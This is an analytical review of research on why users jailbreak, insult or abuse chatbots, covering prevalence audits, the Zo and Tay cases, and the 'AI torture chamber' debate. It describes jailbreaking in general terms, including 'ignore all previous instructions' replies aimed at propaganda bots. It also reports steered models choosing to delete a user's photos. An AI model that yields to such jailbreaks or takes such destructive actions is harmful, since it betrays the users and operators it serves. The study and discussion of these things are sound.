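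The interviewers asked directly about outside rewards, and many people mentioned social credit. About 100,000 people saw one person's post about getting ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*. A former improvisational comedian said that publishing the results and responding to the audience was part of the play. Griefers who want a bad reputation also need an audience, but these jailbreakers mostly wanted to be thought funny or clever.

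They also had norms, as one would expect from research on games. One interviewee was anxious to make clear that other people had invented most of the jailbreaks in his blog post. Another thought it didn't matter if someone coaxed a rude reply out of a private chatbot, where nobody else would see it. But he said that tricking a social media bot into insulting other people was "bad" because it was an indirect way of trolling them.

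Inie and colleagues conclude that red teaming is non-malicious, but their method was very unlikely to produce a different answer. They first approached the most active people in public discussions of jailbreaking, then asked them to suggest others. Someone who wanted a working scam would have had little reason to join those discussions and even less to accept an interview. The researchers acknowledge that interviewees were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. They also define "red teaming" as attacking without malice, so their conclusion is partly a matter of definition.

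The interviewees may also have been careful about how they came across. One spoke of wanting to subjugate AI agents and later asked not to have his name attached to the remark. The interviews are good evidence that curiosity, fun, concern and social credit are motives for jailbreaking, but they don't show how often jailbreakers have worse ones.

### Ordinary users who get past a refusal

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a survey of 906 adults in the United Kingdom who used chatbots at least weekly. The survey, conducted in June and July 2024, included people who would not call themselves jailbreakers. Of the 906 respondents, 231 said they had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had intentionally refused at first.

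Those who had tried could give several reasons. Exploring the chatbot's abilities or limits was a reason for 129 people, fun or entertainment for 121, and getting the information they wanted for 120. Each reason applied to a little over half the group. The paper's count of 191 people with a single motive doesn't fit its other figures. If 65 people gave two reasons and 38 gave all three, as reported, the totals imply that 126 gave only one. By that count, about 45 percent of those who chose any of the listed reasons had more than one.

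The survey respondents differed most from the interviewees in their interest in information. The enthusiasts wanted to see whether a model would describe a crime, and few seem to have needed the description. About half of the survey respondents who had tried to get past a refusal wanted the answer. The question was broad enough to include someone who reworded a reasonable request, so many of these attempts may have been closer to disputing a refusal than to breaking a safeguard. One respondent had been writing a book and needed a gory scene. Another said that the chatbot had misunderstood and that "I was doing nothing wrong". Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of these attempts.

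The survey let respondents choose fun, information, exploring limits, or "other", and only two people supplied a reason of their own. Respondents were unlikely to volunteer that they were angry or wanted to hurt someone. The three listed motives were about equally common, but the survey doesn't establish that other motives were rare.

### Young people who insult characters for fun

Neither the interviews nor the survey dealt with people who insult chatbots. Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, studied young users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with characters that other users have written. Marcus Carter also co-wrote the chapter on guilt in *DayZ*, so this is a rare case of a game scholar studying chatbot users directly. The team read discussions on the platform's official Discord server and analysed 148 posts by people who said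 they were under 18. (Character.AI announced in 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s.)

Some of these users enjoyed insulting the characters, provoking them, or trying to make them swear. "Sometimes I like messing with bots," one wrote, because it was fun to see the different replies. Others acted out kidnappings and shootings. One posted a screenshot in which they repeatedly struck a character with lightning. Blake and colleagues call the more extreme examples transgressive play and compare them to the way players of *The Sims*, a game about simulated households, deliberately make their characters miserable. An older user remembered playing out long torture scenes as a child and insisted that they were only for fun and "meant nothing".

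Much of this play was transgressive only in a limited sense. One character, Alice the Bully, had taken part in more than 316 million chats. A 15-year-old found her through a YouTube video about what happens when a bully meets another bully. Somebody who trades insults with Alice is doing what her creator presumably expected, and so is close to being her implied player. One young user complained that villains would "suddenly have morals" and refuse to murder anyone, and blamed the chatbot for spoiling the game.

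Users who insult a general-purpose assistant can't say that somebody designed it to be insulted. The Character.AI study shows that people can insult a chatbot for fun, without anger, but not that they usually do. It relies on a few posts from a community of enthusiasts writing to their peers, and teenagers may not want to tell other teenagers that a chatbot upset them.

Blake and colleagues warn that researchers who look for harm may mistake playful trolling for distress. Researchers could also mistake distress for play, since some users in the same community made gloomy, emotionally intense characters to help them vent anger. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), another study of Character.AI users, found that some dominate chatbots to experience power and control. This sounds more like Zo's manipulators than like a teenager teasing Alice.

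A user may also have different motives at different times. A 14-year-old on the Discord server made characters for role-play, but at other times used them to "rant and vent", and sometimes "created chaos with them". In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 22 people chatted with a companion bot over several weeks. Half systematically tested what it could do, and some trolled it for fun when they were bored or in the mood. Sorting conversations therefore makes more sense than sorting people. The Zo study assigned each person a single motive for months of chat, which may be another reason its judges disagreed so often.

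### Motives and their signs

The table below is a rough guide for reading a conversation. It combines these findings with the kinds of transgressive play from game studies.

| Motive | Visible signs | Type of play |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Quick changes of topic; questions about what the assistant can do; little interest in a limit once it is clear | Play against the design, as a way to find its limits |
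| Enjoying the puzzle | Many inventive attempts at one refusal; delight when one works; a result that is absurd or of no use to the user | Play against the design, similar to an exploit |
| Attention | A tour of offensive topics; pressure on any weak point to get the worst reply; a screenshot posted online | One-sided play; taboo play if even the joke is unacceptable |
| Teasing | Insults as part of a joke or story; interest in the assistant's comeback | Brink play, or taboo play if the theme is extreme |
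| Power | Orders, humiliation or "training" that continue over many sessions | Uncertain; possibly taboo play |
| Anger | An ordinary start; insults that follow an error or apparent slight and then increase; apologies ignored | Usually none |
| Wanting the answer | The same practical request in new words; an explanation of why the user needs it; departure once it arrives | None, though the method may resemble an exploit |
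| Concern or paid work | Results passed to the developer or published as a warning | Red teaming; play with an external goal if the user also enjoys it |
| Intent to harm | A real target; insistence on details that would work in practice; no interest in a joke or fictional version | None needed, though the user may enjoy it |

Some of these signs are better supported than others. The signs for attention, power and anger come largely from Zo's logs, with some support from the timing of insults in Zeng and colleagues' data. The signs of an intent to harm are guesses about what such a person would need, because nobody questioned in the studies admitted to that motive. A missing sign means little. Most of the jailbreakers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed kept no organised record of their attempts, so a messy conversation may still have a serious purpose.

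### An ambiguous conversation

This invented conversation uses several of the sample lines in Brinkman and Grudin's paper. A user asks a chatbot, "What is 1+1?" and gets the right answer. The user then asks, "Do you shoot up heroin?" and the chatbot says it would rather talk about something else. The user replies, "That was rude," and asks about heroin twice more in different words. The chatbot deflects both times, and the user calls it a stupid bot, adds "We need to train you", and leaves.

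The opening looks like curiosity. The question about heroin could be curiosity too, but trolls also asked questions of this kind to find a weak point. Asking it three times counts against idle curiosity, since a curious person would have learned from the first reply that the chatbot avoids the subject. The repetition fits someone who enjoys the puzzle or wants a screenshot, but the user shows little inventiveness and gives up quickly for a troll.

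"That was rude" was a typical line from Zo's venting abusers. It could equally be a joke, as the user has just asked a chatbot about its drug habits. But the insult comes late, after a series of deflections, which suggests frustration. "We need to train you" is even harder to classify, because Zo's manipulators used this line, but some of its technical testers also tried to train it by explaining basic concepts or repeating ideas they wanted it to learn.

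The user was most likely curious or playful and then became annoyed. I would not put much weight on that explanation from the log alone, and an operator shouldn't either. If the user's other sessions show them coming back every evening to give orders, a desire for power becomes a better explanation. If the heroin exchange turns up on a forum with a mocking caption, the user probably wanted attention. Asking the user might help most, although people don't always know why they did something, or say so when they do.

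Nothing in the conversation suggests an intent to harm. If the user had instead repeatedly asked how to find a named colleague's home address, the jokes would be much less reassuring, because an address is just as useful to a stalker who was joking when he asked for it. An operator can decide how to handle a request like that without first working out the motive.

### Motives that play does not explain

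Transgressive play best explains the behavior of people who enjoy testing the limit itself. It explains why somebody would spend an afternoon trying to get instructions for raising the dead, and why a failed attempt can be as entertaining as a successful one. It also explains much baiting, where the user needs a rule to break and an audience to show the result to. Teasing fits too, at least when the user sees the exchange as a joke or a story.

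Wanting a withheld answer is a different motive from play. A user who is trying to finish a novel and has to get round a refusal would rather not have been refused, whereas an enthusiast would have no game without the refusal. Research on games still helps a little, because some of the players Mia Consalvo interviewed cheated because they were stuck, and a user who rewords a refused request is often stuck in much the same way. But being stuck would explain the behaviour equally well in someone who was not playing. About half of the people in Grosse and Ebert's survey who had tried to get past a refusal said that wanting information was one reason, so any account that treats jailbreaking as play has a large gap.

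Anger is the other large gap. Game researchers know about angry players, including retaliators who grief others in revenge, but a retaliator has a person to get even with and can watch that person suffer. Zo's raging users had only a chatbot, and they kept cursing when it did not answer. Nobody else was there to impress, so the griefer who wants a bad reputation is a poor model for them, and somebody kicking a broken vending machine may be a better one.

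The manipulators fall somewhere in between. They kept up elaborate stories for a long time, which looks like play, and Brinkman and Grudin describe them as persisting in a role-play whatever Zo replied. The analysts could not tell whether these users didn't realise that Zo could not be broken down or didn't care. A user who knows this may be playing a nasty game with an object, but one who doesn't is trying to hurt what they take to be someone.

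Play can also be malicious. When Zo began offering a helpline link to people who expressed suicidal intentions, trolls pretended to be in distress to send emergency services on false missions, and Microsoft had to withdraw the feature. The trolls may well have found the prank funny, as griefers often do.

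## Measuring how common the behaviour is

The audit by Zeng and colleagues tried to count users' attacks on assistants in 777,453 English conversations with 25 language models. The conversations date from April to August 2023 and come from a site for comparing models, so the rates do not describe how people treat today's assistants. The audit is more useful for its method and for patterns that may hold elsewhere.

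Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, who collected the conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), describe the site's visitors as mostly hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest models. Anyone could use the site free without registering, and the default model was Vicuna, an open model without safety training. Some batches of near-identical messages may have come from scripts. Hostility is therefore probably more common in these conversations than in ordinary use of AI assistants.

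### Two detectors that barely agree

Zeng and colleagues searched 1,498,473 user messages with two detectors. The first is a list of word patterns in eight categories: profanity, insults, threats, identity-based hate, jailbreak attempts, aggressive demands, false claims of authority, and pressure for sexual content. "You're useless", for example, counts as an insult. The second is OpenAI's content-moderation classifier, a model that labels messages by type of toxic content. The dataset already included the classifier's labels for every message, and the researchers used the four labels for harassment and hate as the closest match to hostility.

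The list flagged 31,755 turns and the harassment labels flagged 16,484, but only 3,240 turns were in both groups. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.12, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction matters because both detectors leave nearly all turns unflagged. They agreed on 97.2 percent of turns, but two detectors flagging turns at random at the same rates would agree on 96.8 percent.

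The detectors give different results because they measure different things. A jailbreak attempt may contain no offensive words, so the classifier doesn't flag it. A polite request for a racist joke matches nothing on the list, but the classifier may flag it as hateful even though the user isn't attacking the assistant.

Zeng and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge whether samples of the flags were right. Of 223 turns that only the harassment labels had flagged, 18 (8.1 percent) were aimed at the assistant. The list's jailbreak flags were right 82.4 percent of the time, its insult flags 30 percent, and its profanity flags only 11.5 percent. The list flagged swear words in stories and pasted text, and its patterns for aggressive demands caught harmless instructions to answer "yes or no". One of the researchers relabelled 107 items without seeing the judge's answers and mostly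 agreed with it. But this check included none of the list's jailbreak flags, which contribute more to the corrected total than any other category.

The classifier also misses much of the toxic content. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled 10,166 opening messages that people had sent to Vicuna in March and April 2023, using software to screen out the clearly harmless ones. OpenAI's classifier caught only 11.7 percent of the toxic messages and 10.5 percent of the jailbreak attempts. They counted 1.75 percent of opening messages as jailbreak attempts. The audit's list flagged only 1.14 percent of opening messages for jailbreaks, demands and false authority combined, so it probably misses some jailbreaks too.

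### Correcting the count

Multiplying each group of flagged turns by the share that proved correct gives an estimate of the real cases.

| Flagged by | Turns | Share correct | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,263 |
| Both detectors | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,134 |
| Harassment labels only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,073 |
| Total | 44,999 | 29.9% | 13,470 |

The total is 0.90 percent of all user turns, against 3.00 percent before the correction. About seven in ten flags were false alarms.

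Flags raised by both detectors were right less often than flags raised by the list alone because the judge applied different tests. A flag from the list alone counted as right if the user really did what the category describes, such as attempting a jailbreak. For the other two groups, the content had to target the assistant, which ruled out a lot of profane erotica. The total therefore mixes two standards, and Zeng and colleagues call it "mistreatment" rather than hostility.

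Only a minority of this mistreatment is abuse in the sense of insults or threats. When the researchers corrected each of the list's categories separately, jailbreak attempts came to 0.35 percent of turns and pressure for sexual content to 0.32 percent. The same correction gives about 0.13 percent for profanity, insults and threats together. The real cases that only the classifier caught add 0.07 percent, bringing abuse to about one turn in 500.

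The correction removes false alarms but does not add the cases that both detectors missed. One of the researchers read 29 turns that neither detector had flagged and found four that belonged in the count. The margin of error on that share runs from 5.5 to 30.6 percent. Even the low end would mean about 78,000 missed turns in the whole dataset, nearly six times the total in the table. I wouldn't take this literally, because the 29 turns came from one small part of the data. All four misses involved solicitation or pressure through role-play, so they don't suggest that the detectors overlooked many insults. Mistreatment in the broad sense could still be more common than 0.90 percent.

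### Whom a model attracts and what it provokes

The classifier flagged harassment in 0.54 percent of conversations with Anthropic's Claude 1 and 7.21 percent of those with FastChat-T5, a small open model. To test whether FastChat-T5 had angered people with bad answers, Zeng and colleagues separated each user's first message from the later ones. A first message can't be a reaction to anything the model has said in that conversation, so it reflects who the user is and what they want, while later messages also reflect what the model did.

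Harassment in first messages varied much more between models than harassment after a reply. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) was 1.14 for the former and 0.44 for the latter. Removing duplicate openings reduced the first figure to 0.88, still twice the second. Most of the difference between models therefore came from their audiences. Zheng and colleagues' figures suggest that audiences can differ even between two sizes of the same model. The classifier flagged a user message in about 23 percent of conversations with the larger version of Vicuna, but only 3 percent with the smaller version, which was far more popular. A few heavy users or scripts could account for much of that gap.

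The correction above weakens this finding. Only about 13 percent of the turns labelled as harassment were aimed at the assistant, so the comparison mostly shows which models attracted people who wanted toxic text. People who wanted to insult a machine may have gone to different models. The data also contain no user identifiers. Someone whom a model refused may have opened a later conversation with an insult, and the audit would attribute that insult to the kind of users the model attracted rather than to the refusal.

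An assistant's approach may reduce hostility even among users prone to it. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes chatbots that tried to get people who had posted toxic comments to reflect on their behaviour. Participants were hostile or trolled the bot in 21 percent of conversations, far above the audit's rates, as expected in a group chosen for its toxic comments. The share of conversations with hostility fell from 29 percent in the first wave to 11 percent in the second, when the bots took a different approach. The two waves involved different conversations at different times, so the approach may not explain the whole drop.

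An operator should be careful about comparing its hostility rate with a competitor's. A high rate in opening messages suggests that the product attracts difficult users, perhaps because of its reputation or a viral post. A rate that starts low and rises as conversations continue is a better reason to examine the assistant's replies.

### Planned openings and growing frustration

In the audit, Zeng and colleagues grouped jailbreak attempts, demands and false claims of authority as "coercive" turns. The list flagged 1.14 percent of first messages as coercive but only 0.53 percent of second messages, and the rate had risen to just 0.74 percent by the twelfth. Profanity, insults, threats and hate were more common later in conversations. Their rate started at 0.84 percent, dipped at the second message, and reached 1.25 percent by the twelfth.

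The rate also rose among conversations that lasted at least twelve user turns, from 0.53 percent at the second message to 1.25 percent at the twelfth. The same conversations became more hostile as they went on, so the rise isn't just a result of angry people having longer conversations.

Somebody who opens with a jailbreak has usually decided to try it before the assistant has done anything to annoy them. This counts against frustration with the current conversation as the main cause, and fits either planned sport or someone who has looked up a template to get a forbidden answer. A gradual build-up of insults does suggest frustration, because few people plan to have a conversation that gets steadily worse, and hostile turns were more common just after the assistant had apologised. The venting users in Zo's logs similarly began with small talk and then turned on the bot.

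The evidence for frustration is weaker than the evidence for planning, though. These rates count raw flags and are not corrected for false alarms. Nearly nine in ten matches in the second group are for profanity, and only 11.5 percent of profanity flags were right. Role-play and erotica can also become cruder as a session goes on, which would produce the same rise without anyone getting angry.

Conversations in the dataset averaged fewer than two user turns, so most ended before frustration had much time to build. The share of insults may be higher on a companion app or a coding assistant, where sessions run for hours, than it was on this site.

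### The scale and effort of jailbreaking

In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) combined six public datasets into 2,224,629 conversations. They counted 110,229 of these, or about 5 percent, as jailbreaks. In roughly a third of the jailbreaks, the model's side of the conversation was toxic too, which they treated as a successful jailbreak.

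The 5 percent is better understood as the share of conversations in which the user wrote something toxic. The researchers counted a conversation as a jailbreak if software gave the user's text a high enough toxicity score, whatever the user was trying to do. This would include a person who swears at a model that hasn't refused anything, and leave out the basketball forecast that Mark Riedl got from ChatGPT. The figure also isn't independent support for the audit, because a million of the conversations come from the same dataset.

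Creo and colleagues mainly studied users' effort. They measured how complex users' writing was in about 104,000 of the conversations, using features such as length, variety of vocabulary and readability. Of 36 comparisons between successful jailbreaks, failed ones and ordinary conversations, only three showed even a small difference. People at red-teaming events at DEF CON, a hacker conference, wrote much like the general public. In the one dataset that allowed a comparison over time, users' messages did not become more complex, while the assistant's replies became less toxic in June 2023, probably because of a model update.

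Creo and colleagues conclude that there is a practical limit to how sophisticated users' jailbreaks get. I think their evidence supports only the narrower claim that toxic messages are about as complex as other messages. The complexity of a text is a poor measure of the work behind it. One enthusiast told Inie and colleagues about losing an hour or two to an experiment, which might have produced only a single short sentence. Many other users paste in a template, and one template accounted for 191 of the jailbreak flags in Zeng and colleagues' audit. Most likely, a few people invent jailbreaks and many more paste them, much as most players who use an exploit in a game did not discover it.

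### Counting people instead of messages

A behaviour that appears in few messages can still be one that many people have tried. If someone sends an assistant a thousand messages in a year and one of them is a jailbreak attempt, it makes up only 0.1 percent of their messages, but they still count in a survey as someone who has tried jailbreaking.

The survey by Grosse and Ebert shows how large the difference can be. Of the weekly users who answered, 28 percent (231 people) had tried to get past a refusal, half of them more than once. Only 351 people had met a refusal, so about two in three of those had tried to get past it. Trying again seems to be the normal response to a refusal, at least if rewording the request counts.

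Cawley's *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (2026) covers a more recent report, which found that a third of US chatbot users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot. 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news item on the same report, states that the finding is based on 8 million volunteered messages to Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT from September 2025 to September 2026. It also describes the third as people who swear or insult regularly, a much stronger claim than having done so once. People who volunteer their chats may not be typical, and a message can contain swearing that isn't aimed at the assistant, as the audit's false alarms show. The figure makes it plausible that many people insult a chatbot at some point, but I wouldn't rely on the exact share.

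### Newer traffic and providers' own data

*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to an update of the audit's classifier figures. It covers 142,808 conversations that people had shared publicly from five services between April 2023 and October 2025. OpenAI's classifier flagged 2.9 percent of user turns as toxic, with rates ranging from 1.3 percent on the search service Perplexity to 4.0 percent on Grok. The comparable figures are 3.08 percent for the dataset that Zeng and colleagues audited and 6.05 percent for WildChat, a collection of chats from a free ChatGPT service.

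These rates cover all toxic content, most of which is probably not aimed at the assistant. Sharing also distorts the sample in both directions. People have a reason to keep their outbursts private, while baiters deliberately share the worst replies, though often as screenshots, which this method would not collect.

Providers could measure the behaviour much better, since they have the complete traffic. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups study about 250,000 conversations each and published the aggregate results. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an academic collaboration with the company, covers 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April 25 to May 9 of that year. Its categories include politeness, attitudes toward AI, and friction between the user and the assistant, so current data on rudeness exist.

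Such data are less suited to counting jailbreaks and rare kinds of abuse. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) says that the company's system drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Staff also withheld descriptions of how users got round the safeguards, but kept most descriptions of what users had attempted. The appendix warns that if the AI model sorting the conversations has to name a problem in each one, it will find something even in ordinary conversations. A study of hostility would therefore need to allow "none" as an answer.

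Claude can end a conversation in cases of severe abuse, and Anthropic has described the situations in which it does so as "extreme edge cases". Claude is supposed to do this only after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to, so the rarity of these cases is weak evidence of how common ordinary insults are.

Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that researchers complain AI companies release only the data they want others to see. Anka Reuel, who co-leads a project that collects real AI conversations, told Guo that no independent source could corroborate the companies' figures. Anthropic's programme partly addresses this complaint, because the outside groups chose their own questions and could publish findings that the company disliked. But Anthropic ran the analysis on its own servers, and the groups never saw a conversation.

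## Judging who is harmed when the target is a machine

A griefer needs a victim whose game he can spoil. The captor in *ARK* had one, a man who spent hours in handcuffs pleading for help on the public channel. A user who torments an assistant in a private chat has no such person in front of them, so the comparison with games is weakest here. The assistant's role in the game is also unclear. Depending on the product and the user, it can be the game itself, an opponent, a referee or a fellow player, and consent and shared rules work differently in each role.

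### Game, opponent, referee or fellow player

Jailbreakers often talk as if the assistant were the game. The most frequent metaphor in Inie and colleagues' interviews was a fortress, with walls to get around and a guard to bypass. Other interviewees described the model as an object to push into a corner or a material to bend. On this reading, the assistant cannot be griefed, its consent is not needed, and the developer sets the rules as a game's designer would. One interviewee defined red teaming as getting a model to do something "that its creators did not want", which closely matches the idea of play against the design.

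A private chat differs from a single-player game, though, because many people use the same system. Tay picked up language from whoever wrote to it, so the 4chan posters changed the bot for everyone. Something similar could happen more slowly where a provider trains its models on users' chats. McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible No More*, a report on chatbots and violence against women and girls, argue that training on misogynistic or sexually violent chats probably reinforces those patterns. If so, other users would encounter those patterns later, much as everyone in *EverQuest II* had to live with the inflation from duplicated money. The report's argument is an inference about how training works, not a measurement of a model before and after training.

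Other users want an opponent to beat, and sometimes that opponent is a person. Brinkman and Grudin describe a six-day campaign in which more than 900 users, coordinating on the message boards 4chan and 8chan, sent Zo almost 200,000 messages. Microsoft's monitors noticed when the word "Tay" suddenly became common in users' messages. The staff blocked the attacks as they came, and at one stage the attackers paused to work out a new strategy. Some of the staff had also joined troll forums to study the attackers' plans.

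The people behind an assistant have something to lose when a user "defeats" it, whether or not the assistant does. Only the user has agreed to a game, though the exchange looks a lot like one. A chess player accepts that she may lose her queen when she sits down to play. Zo's staff had agreed to defend a product, which covers some hostility but hardly threats to publish their personal details. Work on Zo's guardrails also affected employees' mental health, according to Brinkman and Grudin.

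When an assistant refuses a request, it is closer to a referee. If a user kept triggering Zo's automatic blocks, it stopped replying for a while, which the team called a timeout. Timeouts usually made Zo's raging users angrier. This is unsurprising, because a sports referee applies rules that both sides can read and the other players rely on the rulings, whereas a user in a private chat can't see all the rules and there is no other side.

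Some of the users who wanted sexual chat wrote the blocks into the story. They treated Zo as a "tsundere", a stock character who is cold or even hostile at first and gradually warms to the hero, so a refusal became a reason to continue. Between people, a refusal has to be able to stop the game, whatever the script says. Zo's refusals could not do that because users could always read them as dialogue.

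Griefing in the strict sense requires a fellow player. Zo took turns with users at guessing songs from their lyrics, and groups of friends on the messaging service GroupMe kept asking it to predict the winners of sports matches. But Microsoft required Zo to respond to almost every message and had trained it to delight users. Zo couldn't decline to play, so it hadn't agreed to much, even if it had no interests for anyone to override. The group chats are easier to judge, because someone who goaded Zo into slurs while friends were asking it for predictions would be griefing the friends, whatever Zo is.

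An assistant's statement that it enjoys a game, or hates it, is poor evidence of whether it consents. Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit, works with Anthropic to interview Claude about its preferences and well-being. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests this may be like a pastry chef asking a croissant whether it is flaky. One experiment gives some support to that doubt. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) questioned a model that denied having feelings in all eight of its test replies. After they trained it on 1,684 examples meant to remove the denials, it denied feelings in none of eight.

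### The person who acts and the person who bears the result

The interviews by Inie and colleagues suggest that an operator dealing with a harmful conversation can start by separating the person who acts from the person subjected to the result, which is easier than first settling the assistant's role. The jailbreaker who objected to tricking social media bots into insulting people relied on roughly this distinction. In a private chat, the person who acts is usually also the one subjected to the result, whereas a public insult affects a stranger.

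The distinction leads to a short procedure:

1. Find out where the output went, or what the conversation set in motion.
2. List the people at the other end: those who read the output, those it describes, and those the user could turn it against.
3. Ask whether these people agreed to take part and could have left.
4. Ask what they lost, and whether anyone can put it right.
5. Consider the assistant's own interests, if it has any, after the people.

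The second step looks beyond the person who received the output, because the person harmed may never see it. McGlynn and colleagues use the term "chatbot-enabled" abuse for cases in which a chatbot gives a user detailed, personal guidance on stalking, surveillance or harassment. Only the user reads the reply in these cases, so an operator who considered only the recipient would miss the victim.

The user can also be the person who needs protecting. McGlynn and colleagues use the term "chatbot-driven" for abuse that the chatbot starts without particular prompting, such as when an AI companion sends unwanted sexual messages. A rule about users' conduct would not prevent such abuse.

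Abuse of a chatbot can harm people far outside the chat, as it did with Microsoft's Zo. Its team had built a feature for people who wrote about subjects such as depression, body image and suicidal thoughts, but Microsoft had to withdraw the helpline link after trolls feigned distress to "swat" people, which means sending emergency services to them on a false report.

A log of one of these chats might contain nothing offensive, only a user in apparent despair and a kind reply, but the procedure can still be used to identify who was harmed. Emergency crews lost time, the people they visited had done nothing to prompt the visit, and anyone with a real emergency may have waited longer. Users who needed the link were also harmed. Brinkman and Grudin describe a small group who came to Zo to talk about their feelings. Many were apparently young and isolated, some had been bullied online, and they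 could react badly if Zo merely seemed unsympathetic. None of these people had agreed to a game, and the last group continued to be harmed after the trolls had moved on.

Brinkman and Grudin give no figures for the false missions or for how many people had used the link, so the size of the loss is unknown. They distinguish this loss from ordinary baiting, writing that trolls who wanted to embarrass Microsoft were expensive for the company but "not problems for the world".

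### Jailbreaking as resistance

The same procedure can count in an attacker's favour. Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026) argue in *Ignore All Previous Instructions* that people who jailbreak suspected propaganda bots on social media are practising nonviolent resistance. A user replies in public to a suspicious account and tries to make it drop its instructions and do something harmless. Their example is a widely shared screenshot, which they label unverified. It shows an account with a Russian flag as its picture, which had been posting about the war in Ukraine, answering with a cupcake recipe.

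This method is baiting, much like what the 4chan posters did with Tay. But people who read the cupcake recipe learn something useful from it, and it mainly harms an operator who had passed a machine off as a person. Day and colleagues' argument depends on people's tendency to assume that a view they see repeatedly online is widely held. A recipe in the middle of the propaganda weakens that impression without removing anybody's post. Day and colleagues compare this to a feature on X that displayed users' locations, which revealed that several popular accounts about American politics were based abroad.

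Day and colleagues also argue that a mistake does little harm, since a real person would only receive a baffling message. That seems too optimistic. A person who plays along and posts a recipe for fun would look exactly like a bot, and the jokers who spot such accounts tend to arrive in numbers. Day and colleagues do acknowledge the opposite error. As models improve, the attempt will fail on more bots, and readers may mistake a bot that stays in character for a human.

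The paper makes an argument but presents no data. It doesn't count the bots that users have exposed, and it leaves to future research whether exposure changes anyone's mind. It also argues that the practice needs support from platforms or governments to work at scale. The paper still offers a good counterexample to the idea that jailbreaking is always misuse, because here the problem is what the developer or operator wants.

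### The Research Chamber

When a user insults an assistant in private and shows nobody the chat, often no one seems to be affected. Providers' staff may be, since they sometimes read such chats, and Zo's analysts needed special training to deal with the explicit photos that users sent. In the autumn of 2026, people argued publicly about whether there is anything wrong with cruelty to a chatbot if nobody reads the chat.

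The debate began in late September with a project on the code-sharing site GitHub, an "AI torture chamber" that ran small open models and pushed them towards the language of pain. *Someone ‘Torturing’ LLMs in a Robot Prison Has Triggered the Dumbest Debate* (Koebler, 2026) reproduces a September 29 post that asked people to mass-report the project and called the model's testimony "absolutely horrendous". A few days later, *‘Torturing’ LLMs Is Not Real* (Hawking, 2026) described a website called the Research Chamber, which put three models through four "chambers". One chamber tested whether a model in pain would press a button that stopped the pain but deleted its last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model).

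According to Salvaggio (2026), in *What the 'AI Torture Chamber' Debate Got Wrong About the Research*, some critics reportedly sent the creator death threats. Under the procedure above, this makes the creator the only person involved with an obvious complaint. A more measured petition on Change.org, *End Torture, Humiliation, and Coercive Abuse in AI Interactions. Set Ethical Standards*, asked companies and US policymakers for standards on the manipulation of "potentially welfare-relevant states". The word "potentially" meant that the petitioners only had to show that the models might suffer.

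Koebler dismisses this possibility. He writes that language models are not conscious and that training on human text offers no plausible path to consciousness, so the torture chamber was a "glorified text adventure game". Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argues in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes that the evidence does not justify giving models any rights, and that doing so would make AI harder to contain and align.

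Anthropic has taken a more cautious position. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced rules on abusive behaviour towards its models, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) connects them to the company's work on whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral consideration. The A.V. Club mocked the idea in its headline, *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends*.

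Someone who gives up tormenting a chatbot for fun loses very little, so even a small chance that the chatbot can suffer might be reason enough to stop. The same reasoning may also apply to jailbreaking. Tagliabue and colleagues cite earlier research in which models showed a robust aversion to tasks that conflict with the values their developers trained into them, and Fortune (2026) mentions evidence that jailbreaking registers as one of the most aversive experiences a model can have. The word "experiences" assumes that models can experience things, which is disputed. But if the evidence matters at all, it gives hobbyists at least as much reason to stop jailbreaking as it gives others to stop typing insults. It would also give professional red teamers a reason to stop, though more would be lost if they did.

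### What the pain experiments found

The torture chamber used a technique from *The Pain Axis*, so the quarrel was partly about what that paper had shown. Tagliabue and colleagues wrote 200 sentences, half describing pain, including grief, humiliation and repeated failure. The other half, the controls, described things that people might confuse with pain, such as fear or a harmless bodily sensation. They recorded a model's internal activity for each sentence, averaged it over each half, and subtracted one average from the other. They then removed patterns already prominent in the control sentences, which left a "pain direction". In all 25 open models they tested, a sentence about pain nearly always scored higher along this direction than a control sentence.

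The direction was active when a conversation contained harm aimed at the model, including insults, but not when the user described their own suffering. When the researchers added the direction to a model's activity, a technique called steering, the model's replies moved from vague discomfort to talk of worthlessness and failure.

Steering also changed the models' behavior. In one test, a model had to choose, by writing a button's name, between a button that did nothing and one that permanently deleted the user's poems and photos of their children. It chose deletion 75 percent of the time under the pain direction, 13 percent under a random direction of the same strength, and never without steering. The first version of the paper interpreted such choices as attempts to get relief, and its title included the claim that models "act to relieve" harm. The October 31 version drops this claim for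 good reasons. When a button offered relief with no downside, steered models chose it 56 percent of the time, against 86 percent for unsteered ones, although a creature in pain should want relief more. The steered model also tended to name the harmful button whether asked which button would be better or worse to press, so its choices don't show that it wanted to do harm.

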